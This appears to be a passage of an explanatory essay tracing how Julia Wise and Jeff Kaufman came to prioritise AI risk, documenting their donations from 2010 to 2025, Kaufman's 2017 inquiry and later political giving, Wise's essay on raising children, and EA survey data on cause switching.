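### What it means for outreach

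William Kiely thought stories like Wise's could help people make better decisions about causes and help the effective altruism movement understand why some of its ideas fail to reach people. Braid had become resigned to outsiders disliking the movement, but Kiely hoped that a community which understood such stories could change how it behaved and make people more receptive.

The obvious way to act on this is to have more kinds of people talk about AI risk, so that a social worker or a lawyer can hear about it from someone familiar. That would probably work, but it needs care because of Becker-Kahn's objection that a well-matched messenger also makes a bad argument more persuasive. The method is easier to defend if the messenger's job is to get people to listen to the argument, and they then examine it and feel free to reject it.

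Ada almost never felt that the people she talked to were willing to treat her concerns as information. They seemed to be judging whether it was worth trying to persuade her, though she suspected she was often wrong about this. When she asked a question, they tended to send her a link, and if she had already read it, they sometimes gave up and told her it was fine to have different views. She wanted them to set aside expert opinion and explain in their own words what they believed.

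Kiely also linked to a post by Claire Zabel on making it easier to change one's mind about causes, which prompted another commenter, Paul Cousens, to mention the "ideological Turing test". Wise traced the idea to the economist Bryan Caplan. To pass, a person has to argue for a view she rejects so well that its supporters take her for one of them. Ada could imitate the vocabulary of AI safety well enough to get through a meeting, but she couldn't explain why the others believed what they did.

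## Donations, a parallel inquiry and later statements

Readers can check the donations in Wise's story without relying on her memory, because Kaufman publishes a dated list of the couple's gifts in *Donations*, along with their income for each year. The couple encourage other people to give and want to be open about their own giving. The yearly totals leave out employer matches, gifts to political campaigns and salary that Kaufman has given up.

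### An even split from 2012 to 2021

In 2010 the couple gave about $36,000, all of it to the development charity Oxfam America. They gave nothing in 2011, the year Wise read LessWrong, and started again in January 2012 with the Against Malaria Foundation and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. Their income rose a great deal from 2012 to 2021, but how they divided their giving hardly changed. Each year, between 48% and 53% of the money went to global health and poverty, and almost all the rest went to organisations or funds within the EA movement.

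They kept to this in 2017, when Wise began to worry about AI. Of the $142,000 they gave that year, $56,000 went to the Against Malaria Foundation, $15,000 to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and $71,000 to the EA Community Fund, so each side received half. In 2021 they gave $400,000 and again split it exactly in half.

The couple's donations match what Wise wrote in 2022 about supporting both global health and community-building. They never gave to MIRI, and they gave nothing to a group working on AI policy until the end of 2023. Someone who had only the list of donations would date Wise's change of mind about six years too late. Her explanation, that the obvious AI safety work already had enough money, would account for this pattern, but so would a difference of opinion between her and Kaufman, because they decide on gifts together and he was undecided about AI in 2017.

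Some of the half that went to the movement may also have helped AI safety indirectly. From 2020 on, most of that half went to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which Kaufman (2022) described in *Our 2022 Giving* as paying for a wide range of projects to help the EA community grow. Many people in that community had come to care about AI.

### From community-building to AI policy

In February 2022, three months before the essay, the couple gave $5,800 to Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress. They hadn't given to a political campaign since college. Kaufman notes that Wise was impressed by Flynn's work on pandemic preparedness, which both of them had long thought important. Flynn lost the primary and returned more than half the money. The donation to Flynn is the only one for which Kaufman's notes specifically mention Wise's opinion. It suggests that she was already willing to give money to guard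 against a possible global catastrophe when a particular opportunity persuaded her.

The even split ended that December. Of the $183,000 the couple gave in 2022, $121,000 went to the EA Infrastructure Fund and $62,000 to GiveWell. Kaufman had left a large technology company halfway through the year for a job that paid much less. The couple considered giving a smaller share of their income after the move but kept to 50%, partly because FTX's collapse had left EA projects short of money. This shortage may also be why they favoured the Infrastructure Fund, although Kaufman had said only that they planned to divide their giving between the fund and GiveWell.

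| Year | Total | Global health | EA community-building | Horizon and AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $142,000 | $71,000 | $71,000 | $0 |
| 2021 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 2022 | $183,000 | $62,000 | $121,000 | $0 |
| 2023 | $74,000 | $37,000 | $0 | $37,000 |
| 2024 | $80,100 | $16,100 | $0 | $64,000 |
| 2025 | $142,484 | $10,543 | $0 | $131,941 |

In 2023 the couple stopped giving to community-building. Half of their donations went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps experts move into policy and government careers. The other half went to GiveWell, except for $2,000 to 1Day Sooner, which tries to speed up the development and distribution of vaccines. They seem to have kept their earlier rule of splitting donations into two equal halves, with Horizon replacing the community fund.

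Kaufman's entries for Horizon and 1Day Sooner refer readers to a recommendation, probably *Suggestions for Individual Donors From Open Philanthropy Staff* (Berger, 2023), since that post suggests both organisations. In it, Julian Hazell argued that governments need their own experts on AI and biotechnology, and that Horizon had a good record of finding such people and helping them into government jobs. Hazell also wanted more donors to contribute, so that Open Philanthropy would provide less than half of Horizon's money. Horizon's fellows work on many subjects besides AI, so the donation to it was only partly a gift to AI safety.

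Hazell's second reason suggests a use for small donations despite the lack of openings for small donors that Wise had described in 2022. Small donors could make Horizon less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which Open Philanthropy could not do by giving more money itself. Informed donors still disagreed about whether Horizon was a good choice. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, another donor's review of groups working on AI risk, lists Horizon among those the donor would not fund.

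Open Philanthropy (2024) suggested Horizon again on 2 December 2024. Six days later the couple gave $80,000, of which 80% went to Horizon and the rest to GiveWell.

### Where the 2025 money went

Kaufman counts $142,484 in donations for 2025. The couple gave it in three payments, two of which were delayed until January 2026 because they were giving stock. The American Security Fund and the Secure AI Project each received $50,156. The couple divided the remaining $42,172 equally between GiveWell, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Civic AI Security Program and the Alliance for Secure AI Action. GiveWell received about $10,500, or 7% of the year's total.

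Allegiance Strategies (2025), a firm that lobbies for the American Security Fund, described it to the US Senate as a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and biosecurity. The firm lobbied on bills about AI risk management, the security of computer chips and the biological dangers of AI, among others. Some of the couple's gift may therefore have paid for work on biosecurity. Kaufman has followed advice on political candidates from groups including the Secure AI Project. The Alliance for Secure AI Action is presumably the campaigning arm of the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*, that group educates the public about the risks of advanced AI and launched a six-figure advertising campaign in June 2025, with different messages for different political audiences.

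All of these donations went to policy, advocacy or journalism, and none to technical research of the kind MIRI did. That fits Wise's 2022 remark that AI policy made more sense to her than MIRI's work.

The couple's giving to global health fell from $200,000 in 2021 to about $10,500 in 2025. Much of the drop was unrelated to AI, because they had far less to give after Kaufman changed jobs. If half of their 2025 donations had still gone to global health, it would have received about $71,000. The smaller total therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall, and their new priorities account for the rest.

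Kaufman lists a further $29,200 in campaign donations for 2025, nearly all to two candidates for Congress, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. He also gave up $61,000 of his salary at SecureBio, where he is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics. In February 2026 the couple gave another $50,059 to the AI Policy Network.

### Kaufman's inquiry in July 2017

In the year that a colleague's alarm got through to Wise, her husband investigated the same question very differently, by reading about it and interviewing researchers. Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, describes spending most of July trying to evaluate the risk from AI smarter than humans, posting updates as he went. Interviewees could see a draft before deciding whether he would publish the conversation under their name, anonymously or not at all. He thanked 15 people by name, including Dario Amodei and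 Paul Christiano, and several others who had spoken to him anonymously.

Kaufman found that very capable researchers disagreed on basic questions, such as what current systems could do and how soon they would improve. Some thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to go badly, and others thought it was overwhelmingly likely to go well. The machine learning researchers he spoke to were mostly negative about MIRI's theoretical approach. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected to untested theory much as Kaufman had in 2015. He thought that if nobody could tell whether the work was progress, it probably wasn't.

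Kaufman was more hopeful about improving the safety of existing systems, for example by teaching them goals through human feedback instead of writing the goals by hand. Such work was directly useful if human-level AI was close. If it was far off, later researchers would have better tools and a clearer idea of what to work on, but training safety researchers early would still have some value, as would keeping the rest of the field from deciding that safety was somebody else's concern.

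He thought human-level AI was pretty far away and favoured slow, steady growth in the number of people working on safety. He wasn't convinced either way about whether AI risk should be a high priority. He thought a better answer was possible but would take much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had.

Kaufman's inquiry was close to the method Becker-Kahn later wished Wise had used, but after a month he still had no firm answer. Deferring to experts would also have been hard, because they disagreed widely. Unlike Wise, Kaufman came away with a written record of what he believed and why, which he could compare with his later views.

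### How Kaufman changed his mind

Six months later, in *Thoughts on Existential Risk* (Kaufman 2018), Kaufman was still doubtful. He accepted that future people matter and that there could be a great many of them, but his main objection was that without good feedback, nobody could know whether efforts to prevent extinction were helping. He could have pointed to the movement's growing consensus that such risks deserved more attention, but he wrote that this was not how he worked and "not really EA". He had also been unhappy with the couple's giving since at least 2016, because he had no time to research it properly. If he didn't sort this out during the year, he thought he might put money aside instead of giving it to GiveWell's top charities. The couple nonetheless gave more than $106,000 to two malaria charities that year.

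By June 2022 he had become much more sympathetic. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, he reread his 2015 talk and judged part of its treatment of existential risk "mostly wrong". The talk had distinguished preparatory work, such as finding out what would be worth doing, from work that directly makes the world better, such as handing out bed nets. He had said he knew of no good project against existential risk that existing funders were overlooking. Looking back, he thought this ignorance had itself been a good reason to fund research to identify such projects. Other people had done that research and found useful things to do, particularly in biosecurity.

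Kaufman was therefore correcting his view of what people could do about existential risk, and did not say that he had underestimated the danger from AI. He changed jobs at about the same time, but still saw no strong reason for donors to move their money away from global poverty.

### Giving 81% of a year's income

The couple had aimed to give half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings and gave 81%. Kaufman explained in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) that they gave more because he and Wise believed they were in a critical window for preventing very powerful AI from being disastrous. They also expected people who had made money in the AI boom to give much more soon, and thought donations made before then could build the organisations that would later spend that money well.

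Kaufman saw roughly three possible futures. If AI went very badly, long-term savings would be mostly useless. If it went very well, the world would be so rich that the family wouldn't need them. Their savings would give them a better life only if AI turned out to matter little, and he thought the chance of that was getting small. He had decided that the couple should stop contributing to their pensions too. This was less risky because they would still have about $1 million if they paid off their house, and they received $4,800 a month in rent.

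Kaufman put the chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55%: 10% for disaster, 10% for a very good outcome and 35% for something strange that was neither. Two years earlier he had put the chance of major upheaval by 2026, from any cause including war, at about 10%. He warned readers not to put much weight on the new numbers. They leave a 45% chance that life will be fairly normal in 2028, so his case for running down savings depends on expecting bigger changes after that. Wise may not share his estimates.

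A few months later, Kaufman moved further from the kind of giving the couple had started with. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026), he said he thought he should make gifts to candidates his main form of giving. US law limits how much anyone may give to a candidate, so a billionaire can give no more than Kaufman can. Much of the new money from AI, including from Anthropic employees, is in charitable funds that cannot give to candidates. Small donors therefore have an advantage in political giving that they lacked in 2022.

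But it is hard to tell whether such gifts help, which had been Kaufman's main objection to work on existential risk. Bores lost his primary that June by 39% to 35%. A commenter, Manuel Allgaier, reported that outside groups had spent $8 million against him and $19 million for him, or about $270 for each vote cast. Another, Ian Turner, thought it was much harder to know where to give in politics than to follow GiveWell's recommendations. Kaufman replied that GiveWell's evaluators have a hard job too, and that he follows the recommendations of a working group run by Eric Neyman. Turner answered that outsiders can check GiveWell's reasoning, but people who evaluate campaigns have to keep much of what they know private. Kaufman, who had been reluctant to rely on other people's judgement in 2018, was now relying on it in a field where outsiders can check less of it.

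He found the change "kind of depressing". He had felt the same when he moved from mainly funding work on global poverty to trying to reduce catastrophic risk, because that move took him further from people who would very clearly benefit from his money now.

### Wise on raising children

Wise wrote about AI again in February 2024, in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (Wise, 2024). She describes a kind of twilight in which things are about to change and she can't tell whether they will get darker or brighter. She mostly pictures her children living fairly normal lives "with better phones". She finds it hard to imagine the alternatives, which include AI killing many people and a world in which nobody lacks anything.

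In the essay, Wise asks whether it is fair to have a child who may die young, and concludes that she thinks it is. She thinks it is better to have a reasonably happy life cut short than never to be born. She would consider her own children's lives very worthwhile even if they had only another 5, 10 or 20 years. It seems to her that most children have a pretty good time from about the age of one, though she admits that the data on children's happiness are poor.

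The argument amounts to adding up the value of each year of a life. Suppose a child's first year counts for 0 and each later year for +1. Ten years then come to +9, which is less than eighty years would bring but better than nothing. If the life then ended with three years of terrible suffering at −5 each, the total would fall to −6. Wise recognises that her argument assumes death is the worst that could happen, and she says she hasn't properly thought through cases of dystopia or torture. One commenter doubted that the assumption was safe.

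Wise is more confident in this essay than she was in 2011 that life is worth having, but she considers the lives of children like her own, not those of the worst-off people or animals. She could hold this view and still worry about net-negative lives.

She is more cautious about timing. She suggests that parents today may be like parents in 1750 who were training their children as blacksmiths just before the factories came. But she points out that factories took a long time to replace blacksmiths, so it would have been premature to stop teaching the trade in 1750. She also notes that many religious groups have wrongly expected the world to end, and she doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who fails to prepare her children for an ordinary future. She says she may be entirely wrong, or wrong only about the timing.

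She responds by making changes that would do little harm if she is mistaken. The children still go to school, but the family travels more, even when that means missing some classes. She also thinks it would be corrosive if people working on AI came to treat forgoing having children as proof of dedication. Braid makes a similar complaint about the pressure to prove oneself in early AI safety.

The essay reached readers well outside the movement. Wallace (2025) opened a *New York* magazine article, *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, with Wise and credited her with putting a new kind of parental anxiety into words.

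### How many others changed cause

Many people in the movement have made a similar change. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of 1,944 respondents said they now prioritized a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Among those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and about 54% now chose the long-term future, a category that includes AI and other catastrophic risks.

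Since 57% and 54% add up to 111%, at least 11% of those who had changed must have made both moves, as Wise roughly did, and at most 54% can have. That is between 5% and 23% of everyone who answered the question. Her path was fairly common, though most respondents had not taken it. She is also hard to classify, because she took up AI risk without giving up on global health.

The survey also has some bearing on Wise's idea that belonging to a group affects which causes people choose. Members of LessWrong were about 20 percentage points more likely than other respondents to choose the long-term future, after the researchers controlled for other differences. More women chose global poverty than any other cause, while men leaned toward the long-term future. Neither pattern shows that groups change people's minds, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to join LessWrong. Together,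 the factors in the researchers' model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices.

Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report how popular each cause was but not how many individuals had switched. Support for work on AI risk had risen steadily since 2015 and by 2024 was level with support for global health at the top. Some of that rise could come from new members rather than from people changing their minds. On average, respondents thought about 37% of the movement's resources should go to causes that help people in the near term, and even the most engaged put the figure at about 30%. Wise and Kaufman gave 7% of their 2025 donations to GiveWell, so they had moved much further from global health than the typical respondent wanted the movement to go.
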